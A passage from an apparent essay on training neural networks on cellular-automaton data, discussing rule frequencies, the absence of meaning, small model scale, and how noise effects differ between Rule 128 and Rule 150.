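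Experimenters usually draw all rules and starting rows equally often, while in real data a few things are common and most are rare. They could instead make a rule's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. With 100 rules, the most common would then supply 19% of the examples and the rarest 0.2%, and scoring each rule separately would show how much a network learns about it. Realistic frequencies do not always matter, though. Veitsman and colleagues compared a version of their artificial grammar that had realistic word frequencies with one in which all words were equally common, and training on either prepared networks equally well for text.

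Meaning is harder to add, because an automaton's states, unlike words, don't refer to anything, and renaming them changes nothing important. An experimenter could pair histories of the Game of Life with sentences such as "two gliders collide" and test whether a network connects the words with the patterns in new situations. Lee and colleagues regard the lack of meaning as an advantage for their purpose, because a model can't rely on familiar combinations of words instead of working out the rule.

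Most networks in this research are tiny. Even the largest model that Lee and colleagues trained saw only 98 billion tokens of text, while leading language models are trained on many trillions. Their results also show no clear trend with model size that could be extrapolated to larger models. The improvement from automata fell from 8.6% at 400 million weights to 5.8% at three billion on OpenWebText, but rose from 4% at 1.6 billion weights to 6% at three billion on FineWeb-Edu.

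Researchers who use automata can reply that they leave out the complications of real data on purpose. If a network fails on photographs, the cause might be noise, a missing variable, a rare case or a shortcut, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. With an automaton, they can add these one at a time and measure the effect of each.

This is a good defence of automata as a way to find causes, but effects measured separately may not add together. Suppose a network has learned a rule perfectly but misreads 1% of the cells, and all patterns are equally common. Under Rule 128, it will get about 0.7% of the next cells wrong. Under Rule 150, where every misread cell flips the answer, it will get 2.9% wrong. The same amount of noise causes four times as many errors, so we can't use its effect under one rule to predict its effect under another, let alone its effect on photographs.
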